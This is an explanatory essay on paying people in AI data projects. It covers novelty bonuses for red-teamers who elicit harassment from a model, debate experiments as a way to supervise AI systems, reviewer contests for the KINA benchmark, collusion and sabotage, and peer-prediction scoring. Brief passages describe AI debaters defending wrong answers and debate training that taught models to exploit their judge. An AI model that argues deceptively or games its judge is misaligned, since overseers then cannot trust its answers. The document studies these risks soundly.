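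The novelty score may have been a poor guide. Scores were similar whichever approach people used, although some approaches produced far more harassment than others. The bonus therefore encouraged people to change the subject or format of a reply more than to look for another weakness in the model. People could tell from a low score that a reply resembled an earlier one, but not where else to look.

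Novelty pay looks better if one counts only the replies with a harassment score of at least 0.5. Among these, average novelty was 0.425 under novelty pay and 0.406 under harassment pay in the first experiment, and 0.419 and 0.403 in the second. The gains are small, and this comparison is less reliable than the main one because, although the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, which replies passed the threshold depended partly on the pay rule.

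### Why the yield per pound misleads

The draft reported that paying for novelty produced more novel harassment per euro in the first experiment but not in the second, although the bonuses were in pounds. Walter's dissertation describes the apparent advantage as an artefact of the payment formula.

If *h* is a reply's harassment score, *n* its novelty from 0 to 1, and *B* the full bonus, the project obtains a combined score of *h* × *n*. Dividing this by the bonus paid for the reply gives its yield:

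| Pay rule | Bonus paid | Combined score per pound | Yield if *n* = 0.37 and *B* = £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment pay | *B* × *h* | *n* / *B* | 0.37 |
| Novelty pay, first experiment | *B* × *h* × *n* | 1 / *B* | 1.00 |
| Novelty pay, second experiment | *B* × *h* × (1 + *n*) | *n* / (*B* × (1 + *n*)) | 0.27 |

In the first experiment, novelty pay has a fixed yield whatever contributors do, and the yield of harassment pay can't exceed it. In the second, novelty pay yields less than harassment pay unless it makes replies much more novel. Novelty was 0.354 under harassment pay, and the group on novelty pay would have needed about 0.55 to match the harassment group's yield. The comparison leaves out base pay, which contributors receive even if they produce nothing harmful. In both experiments, the half of contributors with the higher bonuses produced nearly all of the combined score, so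 choosing skilled people might save more than changing the pay formula.

Walter recommends setting a minimum level of harm before rewarding novelty. A project could pay nothing for replies below that level and base the bonus for the rest on novelty alone, so that contributors could stop trying to raise the harassment score once a reply was harmful enough. It could also compare new replies only with earlier ones that had met the minimum. The experiments did not test this rule, which would still depend on a reliable judgement of harm. Before the experiments, the same researchers had proposed having separate validators, with incentives of their own, judge harm, according to ZEW, the economic research institute in Mannheim where they worked.

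## Paying people to persuade a judge of opposite answers

The judges at DEF CON could check a red-teamer's claim against the event's logs. Many judges have no such record and know much less than the person making the claim. In a debate, two people who know the subject argue before the judge for different answers, at least one of which is false. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Michael and colleagues explain that debate leads to the truth only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

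### Why two advocates can cost less than one investigator

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) made the economic case for paying people to take opposite sides. In their model, as restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a decision maker can choose A, choose B or leave things as they are. She hires people to look for evidence, but she can't see how hard they search and can't write a contract that depends on what they find. She can only pay them according to her decision. If the evidence supports only one side, she chooses that side, and if it supports both or neither, she changes nothing.

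This makes it hard to motivate a single investigator. Someone who finds good evidence on both sides leaves the decision unchanged and earns the same as someone who did no work.

Suppose searching one side costs $6 of an investigator's time and turns up evidence 40% of the time. The investigator earns a bonus if the decision maker chooses A or B.

| Investigator's plan | Chance of the bonus | Expected profit, $25 bonus | Expected profit, $75 bonus |
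|---|---|---|---|
| Search neither side | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Search one side | 40% | $4 | $24 |
| Search both sides | 48% | $0 | $24 |

An investigator who searches both sides earns the bonus only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search adds eight percentage points to the chance of a bonus and costs $6, so it is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds $75. This assumes the investigator commits to both searches in advance. Someone who can search one side first will stop after finding something, because finding evidence for the other side would forfeit the bonus. If each search succeeds at least half the time, no bonus makes the second one worthwhile.

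The decision maker can instead hire two advocates and pay each a bonus only if she chooses their side. If both search, each wins when they find evidence and the other doesn't, which happens 24% of the time. A $25 bonus therefore pays each advocate $6 on average, which covers the $6 cost of searching. In general, the bonus has to be *K* / [*x*(1 − *x*)], where *K* is the cost of a search and *x* its chance of success. The decision maker pays the two advocates a total of $12 on average, compared with $36 for the single investigator, and gets both sides searched.

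The model assumes that the decision maker can recognise evidence and that nobody can forge or hide it. It also assumes that she can commit to paying by outcome, which Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) do not assume in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*. If one advocate finds evidence early, the other can at best restore the status quo, which earns nothing. Beniers and colleagues show that the decision maker then has to pay for the status quo as well, so advocates sometimes earn money without finding anything.

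*Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2016) shows that advocates may also keep quiet when reporting takes effort. Suppose a judge has to choose a number between 0 and 1 and will choose 0.5 if nobody reports the true one. One party wants a low number and the other a high one, and each considers the effort of reporting as bad as a shift of 0.1 against it in the decision. Neither will report a true value between 0.4 and 0.6. The judge sometimes does better by hearing only one party.

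A debate about a question with one right answer fits the model only partly. In the model, an advocate who finds no evidence has nothing to present and earns nothing, but a debater defending a false answer has to argue anyway and gains if the argument persuades the judge. Projects can check quotations against the source to stop debaters from inventing them, but a debater can still take a real quotation out of context.

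### Two studies in which arguments did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest version, using questions from *QuALITY*. They hired 14 debaters on Upwork, a freelancing website. Each debater read a whole story and argued for one of two answers to each question, in up to 500 characters with one to three quotations. The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and both arguments. Judges earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right.

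The debaters earned $18 per story, plus a bonus for each judge who chose their answer, which was 10 cents if the answer was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong. The researchers paid more for wrong answers because they are harder to defend. They didn't tell debaters which answer was correct, but someone who had read the story could often work it out.

The bonuses for each question depended on the choices of five judges from a separate group. If 70% of judges choose correctly, the debater with the correct answer earns an average of 35 cents and the one with the wrong answer earns 75 cents. The wrong answer pays better whenever judges choose correctly less than five-sixths of the time. Each extra judge persuaded is worth five times as much to the debater with the wrong answer, so the rule gave debaters the most reason to work hard when they were misleading people.

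The arguments did not make judges more accurate. On about half the questions, hurried readers had been drawn to the wrong option and careful readers had considered it the best distractor. Judges answered these questions correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the debaters' quotations added, and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. As *Advocates* predicts, people paid to support opposite answers seem to have found quotations that a third person could use as evidence. The study had no quotations from a neutral reader, though, so it can't show that opposition improved the search.

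Judges also had habits that debaters could exploit. Ten more words in an argument made a judge 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and an extra quotation made a judge 4.2 points more likely to do so. A debater can add words and quotations to a false argument as easily as to a true one. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

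The researchers suspected that debate needs rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals, chose the 16 most accurate of 32 trial judges, and gave these judges up to five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with quotations but no arguments, 72.8% with the first arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant.

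Judges in this study could abstain, and the researchers set their pay so that abstaining was the best choice for anyone less than 60% sure. They later raised this threshold to 75%, and under the higher threshold judges gave wrong answers about equally often with arguments (13.3%) and without them (13.7%).

Debaters now earned 20 cents for each judge they persuaded of a correct answer and 75 cents for each judge they persuaded of a wrong one, and the researchers counted an abstention as a win for the wrong answer. A debater with no good argument could therefore earn the full bonus by leaving the judge confused. The researchers read a sample of the arguments and found that some debaters arguing for wrong answers had taken facts out of context or lied.

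### A study in which debate beat a single adviser

Michael and colleagues let the judge see only the quotations from the story that debaters chose to reveal, which their software marked as genuine. The judge could question both debaters and decided when to stop. For comparison, the researchers also ran "consultancies", in which the judge questioned a single adviser. The researchers assigned this adviser the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

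The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's student debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. All were university employees, and the judges' hourly pay did not depend on their scores. Participants competed for places on leaderboards instead, so the study tests the effect of opposed goals but not of cash bonuses for deception.

The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Leaving out the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who gave the right answer 90% scored −0.15, and one who gave it 10% scored −3.32. This formula rewards honesty about uncertainty. A judge who is 80% sure averages −0.72 by reporting 80%, but −0.92 by claiming to be 95% sure.

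A debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to the debater's answer. The researchers ranked debaters with right and wrong answers on separate leaderboards, so each competed only with people doing the same kind of task. This accounts for wrong answers being harder to defend and, unlike the bonuses in the earlier studies, doesn't offer more for deception.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, and debates took 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser, evidence that an opponent in a debate would have had a reason to supply.

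Mistakes in debates often happened because the honest debater had left out important evidence (46% of mistakes) or the judge had stopped after one round (25%). The debaters' skill may matter, since debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers. Judges were then right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

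### Why the results differ

Michael and colleagues point out that their debates had no fixed length and that judges could ask questions but could not skim the story themselves. A judge who has 90 seconds to search a text may reasonably pay little attention to two strangers' arguments about it.

The studies also differed in what they compared debate with. Parrish and colleagues used quotations chosen by people on both sides, and Michael and colleagues used a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Both results could be true, because hearing from both sides may be much better than relying on one unreliable adviser even if most of the benefit comes from the quotations rather than the arguments. To settle this, Michael and colleagues would have needed a group of judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments.

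*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a study of AI debaters, offers some support for this explanation. It compared debates with "double consultancy", in which a model judge reads arguments for opposite answers from two advisers who don't respond to each other.

| | One adviser | Two separate advisers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
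| Harder questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Adding an adviser for the other side produced almost all the gain on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones. Judges were as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. Rebuttal seems to help mainly on harder questions, though a human judge who can interrupt and ask questions may get more from it.

### Judges who start out with the wrong belief

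People judging debates about unfamiliar stories rarely have strong opinions beforehand. Two newer studies recruited judges who might, and used AI debaters. These studies can show how people respond to opposing arguments, but because the debaters were AIs, they can't show how human debaters respond to pay.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from GPT-4o in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, which used a single adviser. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points among mainstream judges and about five among sceptics, though the five-point difference could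 be due to chance. When the single adviser argued against a judge's correct initial answer, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to judge one case each about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater or adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

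The rise after debate is statistically significant, but some of it may be regression to the mean, because judges who guessed at random the second time would have moved from 41% to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, chance would produce a nine-point gap in final accuracy about a quarter of the time. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that debate helped these judges, but weaker evidence that it beat consultancy.

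Combining several judges' answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's judgements and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the case before answering again added nothing. A project could pay debaters according to such a vote, so that misleading one gullible judge would no longer earn a bonus. Replacing the people with cheaper AI judges is riskier. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 became more accurate after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to become less accurate.

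### Using misleading arguments as training data

Parrish and colleagues released 2,944 arguments from their first study, half of them for wrong answers. They hoped developers would use the arguments to train models to present the evidence for two competing answers. Developers can also train a judge to recognise misleading arguments by using them as examples. But training a model on a mix of misleading arguments and ordinary explanations, without labels, teaches it to defend falsehoods fluently.

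Collecting arguments from people who are trying to deceive can help honest debaters learn to answer deception. Michael and colleagues warn that if training uses only debaters that are bad at lying, more capable models may later find deceptive strategies that honest debaters have never learned to answer. A model that trains against a fixed judge may also learn the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which debate training made answers to mathematics problems more accurate but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

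Each argument needs a label that records which answer the debater had to defend and whether that answer is correct. The label doesn't show whether each statement in the argument is true. An argument for a wrong answer can consist entirely of real quotations, and in one of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, a debater defending the correct answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

The label should also record the judges' votes separately from the correct answer. Judges were right 71.7% of the time on the questions in the first study, so about 28% of their votes went to the false argument. A reward model trained on those votes learns what persuades people, which is useful for predicting a human judge but dangerous as a measure of truth. Abstentions need their own label, because a debater who confuses a judge has not persuaded them.

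If the answer key is wrong, the labels are reversed, and a model trained on them learns to reject the true argument. Debaters can help find these cases because they have read the source. In the debates Michael and colleagues ran, debaters rated the recorded answer as fully ambiguous 10% of the time and as probably or definitely wrong 3% of the time. A project that pays debaters could ask for this rating after settling their bonuses, so that the rating can't affect their pay.

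## When reviewers compete with each other

Debaters have to persuade a judge, but nobody checks most reviewers' work, so reviewers paid a flat rate can approve weak questions without penalty. One remedy is to have two reviewers compete for a bonus, which gives each a reason to work harder but may also give them a reason to make each other look bad.

### How KINA pays its reviewers

Jin and colleagues used a contest of this kind to build KINA, a test of 899 questions in 261 fields. Writers had to submit questions that at least three of five leading models got wrong. Questions with wrong answer keys easily pass this filter, so the project relied on its reviewers to catch them.

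Two reviewers independently assess each question under double-blind rules, scoring it for factual accuracy, reliable sources, sound logic, plausible wrong options and other criteria. Both earn base pay. The reviewer with the higher score also wins a bonus if that score reaches a set minimum; otherwise, the project keeps the money. The project then audits a random 5 to 10% of the approved questions and penalises both reviewers if it finds a flaw. Reviewers who repeatedly approve questions without checking them properly lose their place and their pay.

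It isn't clear what the winning score measures. In the description of the process, it is the weighted sum of the marks for the question. Taken literally, that would pay whichever reviewer was more generous, which is the behaviour the project was meant to stop. The mathematical argument for the contest assumes that the score measures the quality of the review, but Jin and colleagues don't say who would judge this. If other reviewers do, they may be judging their own competitors.

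### How large the bonus has to be

A careful reviewer wins more often but spends more time. If Δ*C* is the extra cost of careful work, a bonus of *B* makes it worthwhile when

*B* × (chance of winning if careful − chance of winning if careless) > Δ*C*

Base pay drops out because the reviewer gets it either way. The chances depend on the other reviewer, as in this invented example:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
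|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer wins | 45% | 66% |
| Careless reviewer wins | 15% | 32% |
| Gain from being careful | 30 points | 34 points |

In the remaining cases, neither score reaches the minimum. Jin and colleagues call the smaller of the two gains Δ*p*ₘᵢₙ, and their condition is

*B* > Δ*C* / Δ*p*ₘᵢₙ

If careful work costs an extra $6 of a reviewer's time, the bonus has to exceed $20 ($6 / 0.3). Careful work then pays best whatever the other reviewer does.

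Reviewers value their time differently, so a given bonus will persuade only some of them to work carefully. If the extra cost of careful work is spread evenly between $0 and $10 across reviewers, a $20 bonus makes it worthwhile for at least the 60% whose cost is below $6. The paper's theorem is that, if Δ*p*ₘᵢₙ is above zero, the contest produces at least as many careful reviewers as flat pay. The share of reviews that meet any given quality standard is then also at least as large.

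The theorem assumes that nobody on flat pay makes any effort they would rather avoid. This is too pessimistic. The flat-paid workers whom Ho and colleagues studied seemed to work to an unstated standard, and KINA's own flat-paid reviewers revised or rejected 41% of questions.

Unreliable scoring is a bigger problem, because it weakens the link between careful work and winning. *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, which includes a randomised trial, found that people who judge reviews are inconsistent and biased, much like people who review papers. If poor scoring cut the gain from careful work to ten points, the bonus would have to exceed $60. If the scores were random, or the minimum so high that nobody reached it, no bonus would be large enough.

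The prospect of future work reduces the bonus needed. If carelessness on one question costs a reviewer $2 in expected later earnings, the bonus has to cover only the other $4, so any bonus above $13.33 is enough.

A project could avoid the rivalry by paying a bonus to every reviewer who reaches the minimum. In the example, a careful reviewer reaches it 68% of the time and a careless one 40%, so the bonus would have to exceed about $21. This is only slightly more than in the contest, but the project would often pay it twice, spending an average of $29 per question compared with $18. A contest is also less affected by a scorer who becomes stricter over time, since both reviewers' scores fall together. The project has to weigh these advantages against the harm from any sabotage.

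### KINA before and after the contest

KINA paid a flat rate for about the first 1,000 submissions, then introduced the bonus and the audits together. The project's records show these changes:

| | Flat pay | Contest and audits |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that reviewers revised or rejected | 41% | 58% |
| Approved questions that failed an audit | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Flaws that only one of the two reviewers found | 49% | 32% |

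Jin and colleagues call the figures preliminary and consistent with their theorem, not proof of it. They did not assign questions to the two phases at random, so the writers, the reviewers or the questions may have changed between phases. The bonus and the audits started together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

They describe the first row as the rate of flaws caught, but it counts every question that reviewers revised or rejected, including any that were sound. Under the new rules, a reviewer risked a penalty for approving a flawed question but not for rejecting a good one, because audits covered only approved questions. Writers could appeal, which offered some protection, but part of the rise from 41% to 58% may still reflect reviewers being more cautious rather than better at detecting flaws.

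The last row is ambiguous too. If two reviewers each independently find a share *c* of the flaws, the probability that exactly one of them finds a given flaw is 2*c*(1 − *c*). This is 32% whether each reviewer finds 80% of the flaws or only 20%.

The audit results are the most direct evidence of better reviewing, but they may rest on very few questions. Jin and colleagues don't report how many they audited. If they checked 10% of the roughly 600 approved questions from the first phase and 900 from the second, they found about five flawed questions in the first phase and about three in the second. Chance could easily produce that difference. They also describe the first phase as having no audits, so the 8.7% figure for that phase presumably comes from a later check.

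Other evidence from the project suggests that reviewers still missed many problems. About a third of the questions needed further repair after the review, because a panel of AI judges returned them or a manual check found problems such as missing premises. The manual for writers presents an accepted question on marine chemistry as excellent, but the question gives a carbon concentration for one body of water and the explanation assigns the same figure to another. The explanation also multiplies a concentration by a number of years and reports the result as a mass per year. The recorded answer may still be right, but a careful reviewer should have sent the question back.

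A project could test the bonus and the audits by assigning questions at random to four groups of reviewers, who would get the bonus, the audits, both or neither. The trial would still measure effort more than honesty. The theorem doesn't show that reviewers report what they think, and a reviewer could also win the bonus by working hard to guess what the scorer will reward.

### What a prize does to rivals

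A contestant can also win by making a rival do worse. The economist Edward Lazear analysed this problem in 1989. In a simple version of his model, each worker's result is their own work, minus the harm that the rival does to it, plus luck. Worker 1 wins if

work₁ − harm₂ + luck₁ > work₂ − harm₁ + luck₂

which is the same as

work₁ + harm₁ > work₂ + harm₂ + luck₂ − luck₁

A unit of harm therefore helps worker 1 as much as a unit of work. If either raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, it is worth $5 when the winner earns $50 more than the loser, and $10 when the gap is $100. A worker who would want $7 to make up for the trouble and risk of harming a rival will do it when the gap is $100 but not when it is $50. The employer gains from the work and loses from the harm, so a smaller gap may be better wherever workers can harm each other.

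*Sabotage in Tournaments*, a laboratory experiment, confirmed that effort and sabotage both rise with the gap in pay. People did less damage when the experimenters called it "sabotage". Paying people for each rival they beat, as *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) does in simulations of peer prediction, spreads the money over more places, but one person still moves up only when someone else moves down.

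Reviewers may be able to misjudge a colleague's work, though they can seldom damage it. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) tested this in *Tournaments and Office Politics* with 160 students in groups of eight. The students had 30 minutes to print letters, put them in envelopes and address the envelopes by hand. They then counted one another's envelopes and rated the quality of a sample. A postal worker with no stake in the result did the same.

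Some students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others had the same deal plus a $25 prize for the best in the group. In some of the prize groups only the experimenter's marks counted, and in others the students' marks counted too.

| Average per student | No prize | Prize, experimenter's marks only | Prize, rivals' marks count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes completed | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
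| Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality by the other students | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

When students' marks for their rivals counted towards the prize, they credited each other with two fewer envelopes than the postal worker did. They undercounted most when the other person had produced more than they had, and in nine cases a student recorded a rival's output as zero. They also did less work than students who were offered no prize.

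Carpenter and colleagues attribute the drop in output to fear of unfair marks. Only 60% of the students in these groups said they had expected an honest count, and once the researchers allowed for this expectation, the drop disappeared. But the students answered after marking one another, so some may have been excusing their own dishonesty.

The prize was expensive even with honest marking. It brought in about nine more good envelopes per group, at $3.67 each, compared with a dollar each without a prize. Students in those groups also marked each other down by about one envelope. The evidence for this is weaker, but it suggests that competition can make people less generous even when their marks don't affect who wins.

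Judging creative work leaves more room for unfairness than counting envelopes. In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016), 144 people drew pictures, submitted them to one of several exhibitions and reviewed each other's entries. Every picture accepted for display earned a fixed reward in one version of the experiment, while in the other the successful artists split the money. The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, an account by one of the researchers, reports that many reviewers deliberately gave low scores to pictures competing for the same exhibition as their own. Anonymity between artists and reviewers didn't prevent this, because a reviewer only had to know which exhibition a picture was for.

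Sharing the money made the pictures more varied and innovative, but reviewers agreed with each other less and rejected more good pictures. The 23,627 ratings that Balietti and colleagues collected from outsiders showed no significant rise in creativity.

Writers who review each other face the same temptation when a data project splits a fixed sum among accepted questions. If ten writers share $1,000, rejecting one question raises everyone else's share from $100 to $111. With 100 writers, each share rises by only ten cents, so a reviewer has much less to gain.

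These problems also occur outside the laboratory. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022), a survey of contests in which the competitors help choose the winner, describes employees who gave co-workers lower marks when competing for promotion. It also describes entrepreneurs who favoured friends and family when reporting who deserved a loan.

Someone outside a project can also pay contributors to harm it. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015), in *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, hired people for one online task and asked them to pass on potentially sensitive information from another. About a third were willing, and higher pay could double that number. These workers weren't competing with anyone they harmed, and copying information may seem less serious than faking a review, so the study can't show how many reviewers would take a bribe. It does show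 that more people agree when the pay is higher, and a writer hoping for a $5,000 prize could afford to pay well. *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2014) points out that most projects allow for individual workers' mistakes but few for deliberate attacks.

### When contributors agree not to compete

Two reviewers can also profit by agreeing to do as little as possible. In the KINA example with a $25 bonus, two careful reviewers each win 45% of the time and make $5.25 on average after the cost of the extra work. If both are careless, each wins only 32% of the time but makes $8 on average.

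Either reviewer could do even better by promising to be careless and then working hard, which would bring in $10.50. This temptation should break an agreement between strangers who meet only once. Reviewers who share many questions can keep an agreement going, because each knows that the other will stop cooperating after a betrayal. Some specialist fields have so few qualified people that reviewers may recognise each other despite the double-blind rules.

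Jin and colleagues included the minimum score to deter such deals, since two reviewers who do poor work may both miss the bonus. How well this works depends on how often poor work reaches the minimum. In the example, one of two careless reviewers still wins 64% of the time, which is often enough to make the deal worthwhile. Both reviewers would be better off working carefully only if the project lowered that figure below 42% or raised the bonus above $46.

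The project could instead rely on audits. The deal is worth an extra $2.75 per question to each reviewer. Suppose flawed questions make up 8.7% of careless pairs' approvals, the rate KINA found under flat pay, and 3.4% of careful pairs' approvals, the later rate. If the project audits 10% of approvals, carelessness raises the chance of a penalty by only about half a percentage point. The penalty would have to cost each reviewer about $520 to cancel the gain, or over $1,000 with audits of only 5%.

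A project can't easily collect $520 from a freelancer, but it can withhold pay it still owes or stop offering work. This threat is strongest against people who expect a lot more work from the project, so it is weakest near the end of a contract. Even careful reviewers sometimes miss flaws, so a $520 penalty would cost them nearly $2 per question on average, which their base pay should cover.

Planting questions with known flaws is a cheaper way to catch careless pairs, because the project doesn't need an expert to check the verdict. If one question in 20 contained a planted flaw that careless pairs missed 50% of the time and careful pairs 10%, a penalty of about $140 would be enough. The planted questions have to look like ordinary ones, or reviewers will learn to be careful only with the planted ones.

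Writers and validators can collude too. *QuALITY* paid a writer $1.20 when most of five hurried readers missed a sound question, and paid each reader 20 cents for a correct answer. A writer could have offered three readers 30 cents each to answer wrongly. Each reader would have gained 10 cents and the writer 30 cents. Such deals would have been unprofitable only if readers earned more than 40 cents per correct answer, because three readers would then have lost more than the $1.20 the writer stood to gain.

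Keeping the two sides apart is usually cheaper, and a project can do this by assigning validators at random, hiding their names and changing the pairings often. None of this helps when the pay rule rewards agreement, as *ELAIPBench*'s shared bonus did.

### Giving judges nothing to gain

If contestants have to judge each other, a project can make sure that nobody's judgement affects their own chance of a reward. Researchers call this impartial selection. It removes the motive to mark rivals down, so the project doesn't have to catch people doing it.

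People who judge their own competitors can gain by withholding support from them. Say Ann nominates Ben and Cara for a prize, Ben nominates Cara, and Cara nominates Ben. Ben and Cara tie with two nominations each and draw lots, but Cara wins outright if she withdraws her nomination of Ben. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) points out that conferences usually accept the papers with the highest scores, which gives the same motive to any reviewer whose own paper would otherwise miss the cut.

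The simplest solution is to split the contestants at random into two groups that judge each other and have separate prizes. In the envelope experiment, each group of eight could have become two groups of four, with a $12.50 prize for the best worker in each. A student who undercounted someone's envelopes could then have affected who won in the other group, but not their own chance of winning.

For KINA, both reviewers of a question would come from the same group, and someone from the other group would decide whose review was better. The project would have to pay for a third person's time on each question, and some fields may have too few experts to form two groups.

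The split can also give a prize to a weaker worker. In the envelope example, the two best workers are in the same group three times out of seven, and then one of them gets nothing while a weaker worker in the other group wins. With 20 contestants and two prizes per group, 3.3 of the best four win on average, even if every judge ranks the other group perfectly. With 200 contestants and 20 prizes per group, about 38 of the best 40 win. Splitting contributors therefore misdirects only a small share of the prizes in large projects, but it can misdirect a much larger share in small ones.

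With only one prize, the loss can be much greater. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) analyses a rule that assigns each person to one of two groups by coin toss. The first group votes, and the member of the second group with the most of those votes wins. Suppose the most popular person has 12 nominations. Half the time, that person lands in the voting group and can't win. Otherwise, an average of six of their supporters are in the voting group, and the winner must have at least as many votes as they do. The winner therefore has at least three nominations on average, a quarter of the maximum.

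That is a worst case, and the winner will usually do better if several people have many nominations. But no impartial rule can guarantee more than half the maximum. Suppose Ann and Ben nominate only each other. Any rule must give at least one of them, say Ann, no more than a 50% chance of winning. If she then withdraws her nomination of Ben, she is the only person with a nomination, but an impartial rule can't change her chance of winning, so she still wins at most half the time.

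These rules also need some randomness. According to *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (2023), a rule without randomness that always picks a fixed number of winners can't guarantee any set fraction of the best result. Olckers and Walsh report that much of the difficulty goes away if the organiser can award an extra prize or withhold one. Data projects usually can, and KINA already withholds its bonus when neither reviewer reaches the minimum.

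Impartial selection protects only against people who want to win the prize themselves. A reviewer can still favour a friend in the other group, and two people in different groups can agree to give each other high marks. It also gives reviewers no reason to take care, because they earn the same flat fee whatever they decide, so they can rush just as easily as the reviewers whom KINA set out to improve. To reward accurate judgement, the project has to compare each review with an expert's verdict or, if that is too expensive or nobody knows the right answer, with what other people reported.

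## How peer prediction pays for honesty without an answer key

The simplest form of peer prediction pays people whose answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a game on this rule in 2004, in which two strangers described the same picture and scored when they chose the same word. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, calls such schemes disguised guessing games. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by writing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

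### Pay for agreement and pay for disagreement

Suppose annotators judge whether a model's replies are good or bad. Half the replies are good, and each annotator's private impression is right 80% of the time, independently of anyone else's mistakes. Two honest annotators, Ann and Ben, agree when both are right (64% of the time) or both are wrong (4%), for a total of 68%.

The table shows what each earns on average if the project pays $1 whenever their answers match, and what each earns if it pays $1 whenever they differ.

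| What Ann and Ben do | Pay for agreement | Pay for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | $0.68 | $0.32 |
| Ann reports the opposite of what she thinks, Ben is honest | $0.32 | $0.68 |
| Ann always says "good", Ben is honest | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Both always say "good" | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Ann always says "good", Ben always says "bad" | $0.00 | $1.00 |

When Ann and Ben are paid for agreeing, honesty is an equilibrium, as it was for the sisters. But they earn more if both say "good" every time, which they can do without reading anything.

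Paying for disagreement has the same flaw as a defeat bonus without a validity check, which lets a writer gain by recording a false key. If Ben is honest, Ann more than doubles her pay by lying, so honesty isn't an equilibrium.

Paying for agreement has another weakness, even when nobody colludes. Suppose 90% of the replies are good, and Ann reads one that she thinks is bad. Because good replies are so common, there is still a 69% chance that this one is good, and a 62% chance that Ben will say "good". If Ann wants to match him, she should say "good" too. An annotator who notices a rare fault therefore earns more by keeping quiet about it, and the project loses the reports it most needs.

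### Scoring a report as a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) fixed this second weakness in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. In their method, which gave peer prediction its name, Ann still reports only "good" or "bad". The project uses her report to forecast Ben's answer and pays her according to how accurate the forecast is.

The payment has to come from a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives forecasters their highest average score only when they state the probabilities they believe. If *p* lists someone's true beliefs about the possible outcomes and *R*(*k*, *q*) is the score for forecasting *q* when outcome *k* occurs, the rule is strictly proper if

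Σ *p*ₖ *R*(*k*, *p*) > Σ *p*ₖ *R*(*k*, *q*) for every *q* other than *p*

Two well-known examples are

- the logarithmic rule, *R*(*k*, *q*) = ln *q*ₖ
- the quadratic rule, *R*(*k*, *q*) = 2*q*ₖ − Σ *q*ⱼ²

With two outcomes, a forecaster who believes in the first with probability *p* but states *q* has an average logarithmic score of *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). This is highest where *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which means *q* = *p*. Paying people in proportion to the probability they gave the actual outcome doesn't reward honesty. With a maximum payment of $1, someone who is 68% sure would average 56 cents by saying 68% and 68 cents by claiming to be certain.

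When 90% of replies are good, a report of "good" implies a 78% chance that Ben will say "good", and a report of "bad" implies a 62% chance. The logarithmic scores are all negative, but the project can add a constant without changing anyone's incentives. With $2 added, Ann's pay is:

| | Ben says "good" | Ben says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says "good" | $1.76 | $0.47 |
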